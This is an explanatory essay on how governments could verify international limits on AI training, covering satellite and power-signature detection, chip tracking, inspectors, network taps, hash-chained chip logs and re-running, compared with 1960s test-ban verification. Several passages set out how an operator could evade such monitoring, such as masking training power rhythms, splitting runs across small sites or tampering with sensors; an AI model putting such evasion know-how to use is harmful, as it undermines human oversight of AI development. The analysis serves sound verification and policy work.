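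The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. In its plan for an agreement between the United States and China, summarised in *Introducing Plan A*, it estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips through large sites and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. This assumes access to records that a government acting alone might not get. The remaining 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, roughly the number needed for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days (first row of the table above). These chips would probably not all be in one place, but a state could try to bring them together.

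Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish where it is. A buyer can use a shell company, and customs officers never see chips that a country makes for itself. Horinger, for instance, runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Outsiders would have to estimate production from what they knew of the factories, and the error would carry over into their estimate of how many chips were missing.

People who work at a site may know things that these records don't show, including whether its chips are training a model. Wasil and colleagues propose rewards, legal protection and secure ways to report for employees, contractors and local residents. They cite the American scheme for reporting financial misconduct, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties. Three informants shared $83 million in a case against the bank Merrill Lynch. An engineer in a closed state would risk far more than a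 banker in New York, and the state could restrict contact with foreigners or keep the team small. The Soviet germ weapons programme had a huge staff, but none of them gave the United States proof of what had happened at Sverdlovsk.

### Training, serving users or something else

An outsider can learn a good deal about the size of a large site but much less about its use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it unlikely that satellites can even tell AI data centres from those that do other computing. Epoch AI estimates the power of Google's Omaha site at 237 MW, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* labels the identification of Google DeepMind as the site's user "speculative". Companies often keep secret who rents a data centre, and the same chips may train a model one month and serve users the next.

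A datacentre's power consumption may reveal whether it is training a large AI model. Chips draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange results, so a large training run makes the site's consumption rise and fall about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated this signal at a meter outside the operator's control. The cycle speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or networks clog, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The paper's program instead follows the most likely path of the changing frequency, a technique borrowed from sonar.

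In five-minute simulated recordings, the program detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the recordings without a large run. Of eight ways to hide that were tested, only drastically varying the amount of work in each round worked well. In its strongest form, this hid the training in up to 73 per cent of the recordings, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs. Varying the work so much also makes the model learn less efficiently, and in small experiments the operator needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute for the same result. If that held at full scale, the 12 MW run in the table above would need about 23 to 43 MW to hide its rhythm, which would make the site easier to find.

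These results are good, but Kimpson and colleagues obtained them from a simulated data centre, not a real one. The main job used nine-tenths of the simulated computing power, and a site that divided its chips more evenly between training and inference might be harder to judge. Other equipment with a similar cycle could also set off the alarm. Above all, the meter has to take at least two readings a second, which satellite images and monthly electricity totals cannot provide. Someone has to install it on the site's power supply, normally with the host's consent, so it is not a national technical means. The same is true of sensors on the chips' own power cables. Kimpson (2026) used these in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* to distinguish training from inference on a single real chip.

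The pattern of a data center's power use over hours does not reliably show whether it is running training or inference. A load that follows users' habits might suggest inference and a flat one training, but an operator can fill quiet hours with other work or serve customers in many time zones, and a cryptocurrency mine's load is also flat. Some training also consists largely of inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that in reinforcement learning, a model first generates many attempts at a task and a program scores them, before the developer uses the scores to adjust the model. While the model generates attempts, the chips do much the same work as when they serve users.

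### How far the comparison with earthquakes holds

American seismologists faced a similar problem in 1963 with tremors they could detect but not identify. Small data centres, like small nuclear tests, are the hardest to detect. A violator can also make a training run look smaller by spreading it over more time, much as a nuclear tester could make an explosion look smaller by setting it off in an underground cavity.

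Telling training from inference is harder than telling a nuclear test from an earthquake, partly because an operator can switch a data centre from inference to training by changing the software. A rival that somehow established that a site was serving users in March would have to check again in April. Seismologists could also use a physical difference, the direction of the first ground movement, and could hope to identify more events as their instruments improved. Better cameras will not help in the same way with training and inference, because both use the same chips, power and cooling.

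A late inspection would also be less useful for a training run than for an underground nuclear test. Inspectors could drill for traces of an explosion long afterwards, but a training run leaves files, which the operator can copy elsewhere before deleting the originals ahead of an inspection.

Data centres are easier to monitor than tests in one respect. A test is over in an instant, but a data centre takes months to build and then stays where it is, so a rival can keep improving its estimate of the site's size. That size limits how large a training run the site can carry out. With the assumptions used above, Horinger could perform at most about 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, whatever its operators say it is for. A developer who could link several sites for a single run would have a higher limit.

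## Which AI restrictions could be checked without inspectors

A rival can estimate from outside how large a training run a known site could support, but usually can't tell whether one is under way. The estimate alone is enough to check some restrictions on AI.

A restriction can work without inspectors only if a rival can detect a violation, identify it as one, and do both early enough to respond. Developing a nuclear weapon usually took several tests, so a rival that detected the second or third could still respond. Timing matters more for AI because a single training run can produce a finished model.

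Suppose a government needs one month to notice a suspicious site and three more to identify it and put pressure on the other side. If the site takes 18 months to build, the government can act long before it is switched on. But a 100-day training run in an existing building would give the developer a finished model about three weeks before the government responded.

| Restriction | What shows outside | Permitted activity that looks the same | Can a rival check it without access? |
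|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to building data centres above a set power | Cleared land, cooling equipment, substations | Cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres, unless the halt covers them | Yes, for sites well above the limit |
| Shutdown of named sites | Still fans, cold roofs | Brief maintenance | Yes for the buildings, no for the chips |
| Cap on chip production | Factories, deliveries of machines | Production of other chips | Only in part |
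| Cap on a training run, with large sites closed | Any large site | Little, if nobody may run one | Mostly, if the cap is high |
| Cap on a training run, with large sites open | Size and power of the site | Serving users | No |
| Ban on public release | The product | An update to an older model | Yes |
| Limit on small training runs | Almost nothing | Ordinary office or university computing | No |
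| Limit on algorithm research | Publications, hiring | Permitted research | No |
| Limit on inference | Total power of the site | Training and other computing | No |
| Limit on a developer's internal use | Nothing | The developer's other work | No |

### Construction, shutdowns and chip factories

A halt to building large data centres is the easiest of the hardware limits to check, because construction is slow and visible. An owner might say a new building was for ordinary cloud services or mining cryptocurrency. Governments could avoid that argument by applying the halt to every data centre above the limit, much as the Partial Test Ban Treaty covered peaceful explosions as well as weapons tests. Banks and hospitals would then also have to manage without new large data centres.

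The limit would need a margin for error. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. If the estimates are too high as often as they are too low, an estimate of 140 MW leaves about a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is below a 100 MW limit. Sites estimated at 100 to 140 MW could cause disputes like the one over the 150-kiloton limit on Soviet tests. The governments would also have to agree on what counts as one site, since a developer could build several smaller buildings a few kilometres apart.

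Even a perfectly observed halt to new construction would not freeze computing power, because owners can replace the chips in existing buildings. Replacing H100s with newer hardware like that at OpenAI's Abilene site would provide almost twice as much computing from the same electricity, and the building would look much the same from above.

If an agreement named the data centres to be shut down, the rival would not have to search for them. An infrared satellite might be able to confirm that a data centre had stayed cold for weeks, which would almost certainly mean it was not running at scale. The satellite could not show whether the chips were still inside. The owner might have moved them to an unlisted building, or might be keeping them ready to restart within days.

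In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart write that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. They think governments could probably prevent secret production for years by tracking critical equipment, such as the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. A cap on the output of known plants would be harder to check, because the same plant can make phone processors and AI chips, and the number of good chips it produces depends on a failure rate that companies keep to themselves. The cuts in enriched uranium production promised in 1964 were hard to check in the same way.

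Sales records would help, but of the two main rivals, the United States and China, only the United States can ask Nvidia for its records. A production cap would also leave owners free to use the 20 million or so AI chips they already have.

### Public release, research and internal use

A ban on releasing new models to the public is simple to check, because a rival can sign up as a customer. A company might release a new model under an old name, but a customer who kept a set of hard test questions would probably notice the improvement. Release to a few chosen clients would be harder to spot. A response to a violation would usually come in time if the model ran on the company's own computers, since the company could withdraw it the same day, but nobody can take back a model that has been published for anyone to download.

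The ban is easy to verify partly because it restricts so little. The developer could keep training models and using them privately, including for research on successor models.

Outsiders can see almost nothing of AI research. They might notice that researchers had stopped publishing, but would not know whether the research had ended or become secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, and correctly inferred that governments had classified the subject. The same inference would be unreliable under a ban on AI research, because researchers who complied would also stop publishing.

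Limits on inference would be similarly hard to check from outside, because a rival can estimate a site's total computing but not how its owner divides it between customers, experiments and training. If a company broke a promise not to use a new model internally, a rival would find out only if somebody disclosed it.

### A cap on the compute of a training run

If two governments agreed to ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, their ability to check each other from outside would depend mostly on what they did about large sites.

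If the two sides also agree to have no site above 10 MW, each can check the cap by looking for larger sites. With hardware as efficient as Abilene's, a 10 MW site has about 12,300 H100-equivalents and could perform roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so on its own it would need more than three years to break the cap. Neither side would have to know what any site was doing, as long as it could be confident that the other had no larger one. Satellites, power records and informants can help to establish this, though it would still be hard if the other side were hiding a site.

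The situation changes if the large sites stay open to serve users. The table shows how long three sites would take to reach a cap if every chip worked on the same run at 40 per cent of its maximum speed.

| Cap | 10 MW site | Horinger (170 MW) | Abilene (824 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 28 hours | 4 hours | 21 minutes |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 months | 18 days | 34 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.2 years | 6 months | 2 weeks |

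The shortest times are unrealistic, because a developer cannot do all the steps of training at once. But they show how small a share of a large site a violator would need. At Abilene, a tenth of the chips could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in under five months, and a hundredth could reach 10²⁶ in the same time. The building and its cooling would look the same throughout. Ordinary changes in user demand could easily hide the change in power use, at least from anyone without a meter on the site.

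A cap therefore passes the test only if it makes very large sites unnecessary and the governments close them rather than keep them running for permitted work. Governments might prefer a cap that left the sites open, since they are expensive and many people use them. Inference does not strictly need large sites, so in principle governments could move AI services to many small data centres and close the large ones. The owners of the large sites would have to write off much of what they had spent, and services would probably become more expensive.

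Even with the large sites gone, a government could not check a cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP without some way to look inside buildings. A 10 MW site could exceed that cap in little more than a day, and data centres below 10 MW are hard to tell from other buildings.

### What inspectors would add

Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building superintelligent AI under present conditions would probably kill everyone. They assume a violating state would spend billions of dollars to avoid discovery. They want verification to make a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long for such a state.

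Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Chips come from a narrow supply chain, while there are tens of thousands of data centres, of which only a small fraction are likely to house AI chips. Developers are also getting better at linking separate sites, so the size of any one building is less informative than it used to be. Scher and Thiergart think a search from outside might work if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips mattered. A site with that many chips would use about 40 MW with Abilene's hardware or 75 MW with H100s. They still consider this kind of search too unreliable for an agreement to rely mainly on it.

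In the simplest version of their plan, each country declares its AI data centres and keeps a register of the chips in them. Foreign inspectors check that a random sample of the listed chips is there. If the owner of 10,000 chips has secretly moved 100 of them, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. A satellite could not detect that loss. Security cameras would watch for chips leaving between visits. MIRI's *Summary* says that governments could start such inspections almost immediately, because they need no new technology.

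Inspectors cannot sample undeclared chips, so Scher and Thiergart combine inspections with chip factory monitoring and intelligence work. They also recommend interviews and whistleblower protection, which can help to check almost any promise. Many of the more technical methods they describe still needed years of development in 2024, and they suggest that physical access could often replace them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* gives a more confident assessment, comparing an unapproved training run in front of resident inspectors to a plane trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing. That comparison seems fair for a declared site with competent inspectors, but it does not apply to a hidden one.

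MIRI has also published the full text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which presents the treaty as an end goal for which there is not yet the political will. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allow those between 10²² and 10²⁴ only with its approval and monitoring. Some models that people could already download in 2025 were trained with more compute than the upper limit. The draft's estimate for one of them, DeepSeek-R1, is about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

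Under the draft, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 16 H100s could reach the lower threshold in nine days but would need two and a half years to reach the upper one. They would cost about $500,000 and draw about 24 kW, less than a dozen electric kettles. No outside instrument could find a cluster that small, so the draft gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips from the start.

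The draft also needs inspectors because it allows people to keep using existing AI models. Large numbers of chips would still be running, and somebody would have to confirm that they were not training new models. The draft's restrictions on research depend on access to people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the most advanced research, and they propose interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering to find out what these people are doing. Where the agreement permits medium-sized training runs, inspectors would also check that the runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that forbidden research had taken place.

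The draft acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information. A foreign inspector in an American data centre might learn how a leading company trains its models, just as Khrushchev feared that inspectors would learn about his missiles. The draft lets the United States and China verify each other's conduct independently, rather than relying entirely on a shared inspectorate. A staged version begins with confidence-building and transparency, and the AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 would fit in that first stage.

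### Splitting a run across sites

MIRI points out that monitoring only the largest data centres gives a violator a reason to spread training over smaller ones. With Abilene's hardware, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days needs about 120 MW, which a violator could divide among 12 sites of 10 MW. The violator could then exceed a cap on training while keeping each building within a size limit. Scher and Thiergart think an agreement might therefore have to cover groups as small as about 5,000 chips.

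Sites that split the work have to exchange results over longer and slower connections, and each one needs its own building, equipment and staff. A rival with an independent one-in-ten chance of finding each of the 12 sites would have a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one. Proving what a site is for would be harder than finding it, because a 10 MW building with an ordinary commercial tenant would give the rival little basis for a complaint. A government that had learned to disguise one site could also disguise the others in the same way.

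Governments could respond by limiting a country's total AI computing power rather than the size of each site. A rival would then have to estimate the total from chip sales and power use. Even an optimistic view of public research leaves around a million chips unaccounted for. Such an estimate might be good enough to check a high limit, but it would not be precise enough to check one close to what a single large training run needs.

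### Better algorithms

A fixed cap on compute also weakens with time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After t years, a model that once needed C₀ FLOP needs

C(t) = C₀ / 3^t

The table applies this to a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, assuming a 100-day run on Abilene's hardware and no improvement in chips.

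| Years from now | Compute needed (FLOP) | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 14,600 | 12 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,900 | 3.9 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,600 | 1.3 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 540 | 0.4 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 180 | 0.15 MW |

Within a year, the necessary site is well below the size analysts can readily recognise, and after a little over six years the run would fit on the 16 chips that the draft agreement lets anyone own. If governments cap compute at a hundredth of the level they consider dangerous, they have log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years, before a permitted run can reach the dangerous level.

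The pace may not be steady. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary compute by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years' progress. AI may also be speeding up the research. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that the developer Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But researchers test many new methods by training models, so a strict cap might slow the progress that undermines it.

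Governments could lower the cap every year, but each reduction would move it further below what they could check from outside. The draft agreement instead restricts research, which would make the cap last longer. But the whole agreement then depends on a promise that outsiders can hardly check.

Another answer is to limit what training achieves instead of how much compute it uses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. A better algorithm lowers the loss, so the developer reaches the limit sooner and cannot use the improvement to get around it. However, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) points out that the loss does not reflect the later stage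 of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A rival also cannot photograph the loss. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published charts of their own losses, but readers have to trust that the charts are accurate.

### More inference, and copies of a finished model

A developer can also make a model more useful without training a new one. If a model solves a hard problem on one attempt in 20, and a program can recognise a correct answer, 50 independent attempts will produce at least one success 92 per cent of the time. A rival that had verified the cap on training perfectly would not detect this gain. Closing large sites would limit it, because repeated attempts also use chips and power, but a cap that left those sites open would not.

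The timing problem is hardest to solve once a model exists. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so it fits on a portable drive. If the developer has already copied the model elsewhere when a rival finds the training site, shutting the site might prevent the next model but could not eliminate the existing one.

Late detection still has some value. Running thousands of copies of a large model takes a lot of chips, so a rival could press for the closure of the sites that would run most of the copies. It could also impose sanctions or resume its own development, and a government that expected this might decide not to cheat. This deterrence worked reasonably well for nuclear tests, because Kennedy thought no gain from secret testing could cancel American strength. It would be weaker if one side believed a single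 advanced model could give it a decisive lead. A few copies might also be enough for a serious cyberattack.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping models in a small number of secure data centres, so that nobody can take a copy out, and monitoring those sites closely. This requires the host's cooperation. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments have to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because they would otherwise also need more intrusive controls on inference. For a government without inspectors, the safest course is to watch for the violations that take longest, such as building a site, and to treat them as seriously as a completed training run.

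### What outsiders could confirm of Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions) and the security around its weights, or parameters. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. The company chose this delay voluntarily, but governments might want to impose a similar restriction on each other.

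An outsider could confirm very little of Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next frontier model. Smaller-scale research and service to customers continue, and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the current models remain available. Chips that would have started pretraining in November can run experiments, serve users or give an existing model more reinforcement learning. A satellite would detect the same heat from the buildings whether the chips were pretraining or doing any of this other work.

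Even proof that no large training run took place in December would not show that Anthropic had delayed one, because the original start date was in the company's private plans. Within hours, a commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that if the pause were a cover, an insider would probably reveal it. That is plausible in an American company with many employees, but much less so in a closed state project.

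Amodei announced other measures at the same time, and they differ in how much an outsider could check.

| Measure | What an outsider could confirm |
|---|---|
| No general release of new frontier models until misuse filters improve | Whether a new model goes on sale |
| Pretraining delayed from November to January | Almost nothing without internal records |
| More than 100 technical staff moved to safety and security work | Possibly some job changes, but not what people work on |
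| No use of a new frontier model in capabilities research for 14 days after training | Nothing, including when the 14 days began |

The pause in releases is the only restriction that customers would notice. Eadicicco (2026) also reported it in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that it had already delayed some launches. Here too, an outsider could see that no model had appeared but not whether one was ready.

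Anthropic does not expect the public to verify its conduct from outside. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators employee-level access, which he called "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. The company explained that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because details of its compute and training are commercially sensitive. Anyone trying to confirm a delay in pretraining would need those details.

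METR used internal data and interviews with staff to estimate how fast Anthropic is improving its models, which shows what access makes possible. But Anthropic chose the evaluator and can end the arrangement. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies to act as a real check. A rival government would have even more reason to doubt an inspector chosen by the side being inspected. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

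In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for laws that would slow development. One would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The AI Futures Project has compared the likely effects of these measures, although its forecasts are very uncertain. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because research would continue in the meantime.

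The group expects waiting periods to have a much larger effect. It estimates that if every developer's new models had to wait 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress, AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay that by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. But a waiting period restricts what a company does with a model inside its own offices, so a rival government could not check compliance from outside.

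## Monitoring devices as a substitute for inspectors

A government that refuses inspectors may still accept monitoring devices. When Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections in July 1963, he told Harriman that he would still allow "black boxes", sealed seismic stations that ran without staff. Researchers now propose comparable devices for data centres. Such devices are not national technical means, because the host has to agree to them, but they could record things that satellites cannot detect.

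### The sealed seismic stations of 1962 and 1963

American negotiators had once suggested unmanned stations as a supplement to staffed control posts. The idea returned in September 1962 at a London meeting of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control. According to FAS, three Americans and three Soviets outlined a large network of automatic stations, with sealed recording equipment that would go to an international authority for periodic checks. Three weeks later, in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), Khrushchev welcomed "a sort of mechanical control without men". He offered two or three stations in each nuclear power's territory, in the areas with the most earthquakes, and others near their borders.

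An American paper from January 1963, which the U.S. State Department published with its record of the talks, describes the equipment. Each station would have one set of seismometers for rapid vibrations and another for slow ones. A recorder would store two or three months of data, and "courier-inspectors" would visit to collect it. Some seismometers might have to go into deep holes, away from surface noise. FAS's *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963) reports that witnesses told Congress the stations, though called "boxes", would be large underground vaults, which international staff would seal between visits.

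The Soviet side thought three stations in each country were enough. The Americans suggested ten for their own territory and reportedly wanted seven to ten in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists picked areas in South Carolina, New Mexico and Washington state, and Soviet diplomats said the choice was based on earthquake zones. These areas also contained the Savannah River reactors, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and the Hanford plutonium works, so American security officials might have had their own worries about visiting couriers.

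Khrushchev said he accepted the stations to remove American doubts, although he considered national instruments adequate on their own. The stations would also have exposed very little, since a seismometer records only how the ground moves at a spot the host has approved. That was probably their main attraction for Khrushchev, who worried that inspectors would find his missiles. But people would still have had to install the stations and collect the data, and in early 1963 a Soviet delegate in Geneva was already hinting at objections to "complicated" supervision.

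### Why Washington still wanted inspectors

Kennedy replied in December 1962 that the three sites Khrushchev had first named lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes, so stations there would help to detect tremors but do little to identify them. He wanted several stations around Kamchatka and Tashkent, and thought that others in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan might reduce the number needed on Soviet soil. In January Khrushchev agreed to move two of his three sites.

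Even a dense network would have left some tremors unexplained. In late 1962, Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, wrote in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)* that 100 well-placed stations would cut the number of unidentified Soviet events above magnitude 4 from 75 a year to perhaps 20. Those 20 would be earthquakes that looked just like explosions, and adding more stations would not help. Six to ten stations might achieve half the improvement, leaving about 48. The British government agreed, and a minister told Parliament that the stations could not remove the need for some inspections (Hansard, 1962).

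Wiesner also doubted that a sealed station could be trusted if its host installed it. The Soviet Union might set up genuine American equipment in a way that distorted the signal, so that an explosion looked like an earthquake. Foreigners would therefore have to inspect how the stations were installed and maintained. For 100 stations, this could mean more access to Soviet territory than the inspections the stations were supposed to replace, although the visits would be to known places that the host had chosen.

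Random checks would reduce the burden. If the host had tampered with 10 of the 100 stations and inspectors visited 10 at random each year, the chance of finding at least one bad station in the first year would be

1 − C(90, 10) / C(100, 10) ≈ 67%

which agrees with Wiesner's "two chances out of three". Kennedy suggested another check, in which observers would bring portable seismometers and set them up beside the permanent ones.

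At ten meetings in January 1963, the two sides exchanged lists of sites and measurements of background noise, according to the Office of the Historian. The Soviet delegation then ended the talks. *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12* listed eight points that a treaty would still have had to settle, including who could enter the stations and how their data would affect a decision to send inspectors.

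Before the Moscow talks that summer, Wiesner sent Kennedy a second memorandum with the same title. The United States was by then asking for seven stations, but he thought they would add "relatively little" to American detection and complicate its operation. He was willing to accept the Soviet offer of three or do without any. Once the two governments agreed to leave underground tests out of the treaty, neither needed the stations.

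### Sensors, logs and repeated calculations

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and four colleagues examine devices that could do a similar job for AI. They consider rules on work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and describe six largely independent "layers" of verification. Three use technology: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The devices can monitor only data centres that a government has declared or that its rival has found.

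If a developer reports that a site spent the last 100 days on permitted work, a rival government would want to know whether the chips did that work and whether they did anything else.

Power sensors can help detect undeclared work. A sensor on a server's power cable shows how hard the chips are running, and an analyst compares the total with an estimate of what the declared jobs should have used. The check depends on the accuracy of that estimate. If measured and expected use at OpenAI's Abilene site agreed to within 5 per cent, the unexplained remainder could equal 51,000 H100 chips, enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. An operator could also exaggerate how inefficient its declared work was. If it said that chips ran at 30 per cent of their maximum speed when they ran at 40 per cent, the declared work would take only three-quarters of the reported time, leaving a quarter for something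 else. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable speed as an unsolved problem.

**Network taps** copy the data that chips send one another. Chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, so a tap can expose a run that the operator has described as inference. A tap may also intercept parts of the model, the developer's most valuable secret. Both governments would therefore have to examine the device to confirm that it released only the result of the check. Engineers could fit some taps to existing machines, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

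**Chip logs** record what software a chip ran and when. To stop an operator from rewriting the log later, the chip can turn each record into a short digital fingerprint that also depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ is its fingerprint, and H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Changing an old record alters every fingerprint after it, so if the operator gives the rival each fingerprint on the day it is made, the altered fingerprints will not match the ones the rival holds. The rival learns almost nothing from the fingerprints until it asks to see a record.

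The fingerprints prove that nobody has changed the log since they were taken, but not that the log was originally accurate. To ensure that, the chip itself has to write the log and block software that would falsify it. Many chips already have security features of this kind. But a government may not trust a chip that its rival designed or manufactured, and owners might have to replace chips whose security is too weak.

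**Re-running** tests whether a log is true. During training, the operator regularly saves a copy of the model. A checker picks some intervals at random, loads the copy from the start of each one, repeats the logged calculations on a trusted machine and compares the result with the next copy. If a fraction f of the intervals are false and the checker repeats n of them, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

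1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the intervals were false, repeating 60 chosen at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If the operator had divided a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into 10,000 intervals, repeating 60 would take 0.6 per cent of the original computing, or about 90 H100s for 100 days. The operator would have to keep 10,000 copies of the model, each perhaps a terabyte or more.

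A dishonest operator might still pass by claiming to have repeated one calculation a hundred times when it had run it only once, and using the remaining time for a secret run. The trusted machine would reproduce the reported answer every time. Chips also round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, so an honest result may not match exactly, and a checker who tolerates small differences may miss some cheating. Re-running also cannot detect work the operator left out of the log, so it must be combined with power sensors or taps.

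| Device | What it can establish | What it could reveal | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed seismic station | Ground movement near a suspicious event | Very little | Visits to install it, check it and collect data |
| Power sensor | Roughly how much computing took place | Busy periods, breakdowns, spare capacity | Fitting to servers or the site's supply, protection against tampering |
| Network tap | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | The model, data and code, if the tap leaks | Fitting to many cables, sometimes new hardware |
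| Chip log | Which software ran, and when | The pattern of a developer's work | Trusted security features, possibly new chips |
| Re-running | Whether logged calculations really took place | The model, data and code, if the trusted machine leaks | A small computing cluster that both sides can guard |

Wiesner's installation problem applies to all the AI devices. An operator might put a power sensor on the wrong cable or route some traffic around a tap. Random checks help here too, and the number needed hardly depends on the size of the site. If an operator had tampered with one sensor in ten, 30 random checks would find at least one about 96 per cent of the time, whether the site had a thousand sensors or a hundred thousand. If the operator had tampered with only one in a hundred, the chance would fall to 26 per cent, and at a site like Abilene a hundredth of the chips is still a large cluster.

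### What could be in place within weeks

Baker and colleagues judge whistleblower programmes ready to use and think interviews would need relatively little preparation. How well either works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical layers are much less mature. Many of the devices have not yet been built or seriously tested, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until research and infrastructure improve substantially.

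Some of the missing parts, such as server enclosures that reveal tampering, are ordinary engineering problems, while others still require research. For example, nobody has a reliable way to use a cluster's full traffic to prove that it did only the declared work. There is also no established method for scanning a finished chip to confirm that it matches its published design, which a government would want to do before trusting a rival's hardware.

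The hotline, which used commercial cipher machines and needed equipment at only two ends, carried its first test messages ten weeks after the two sides signed the agreement. After an AI crisis, inspectors could start counting chips within weeks if the host let them in. Technicians could also install commercial power meters at a few large sites, though a rival would have little reason to trust the meters without regular visits.

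Governments could also order developers to start exchanging fingerprints of their logs at once, even with no trusted machine available to check them. Developers already save copies of their models during training. An operator that handed over fingerprints in the first month would be committed to one account of its work, which a rival could test a year later. The exchange would not stop a violation in the meantime, and an operator willing to take the risk could submit a false account from the start. But it would need no foreign visitors and would reveal almost no secrets.

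Secure taps and new chip features could not be ready within weeks. Engineers would have to finish the designs, both governments would have to examine them, and factories would have to make enough for millions of chips. An agreement that had to take effect that quickly would therefore depend on people, meters and outside observation. The parties could add the more precise devices later if they still wanted them.

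### How better monitoring can narrow the room for agreement

Daley argues that better devices could make agreement harder. He considers a pact in which the US and China would each declare training runs above a certain size and let the other monitor them. Developers would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare these with lists of chips and ask for access if the two did not match. The aim would be to give warning rather than to set a limit. Both sides would want this only if neither expected a small lead to become permanent, because a country hoping for a decisive lead would prefer to hide its progress.

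The records would show more than compliance. A series of them might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine even a short report with satellite images, job advertisements and chip purchases to help predict the next model or work out which sites serve the military. A cautious government also has to consider that a rival could store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

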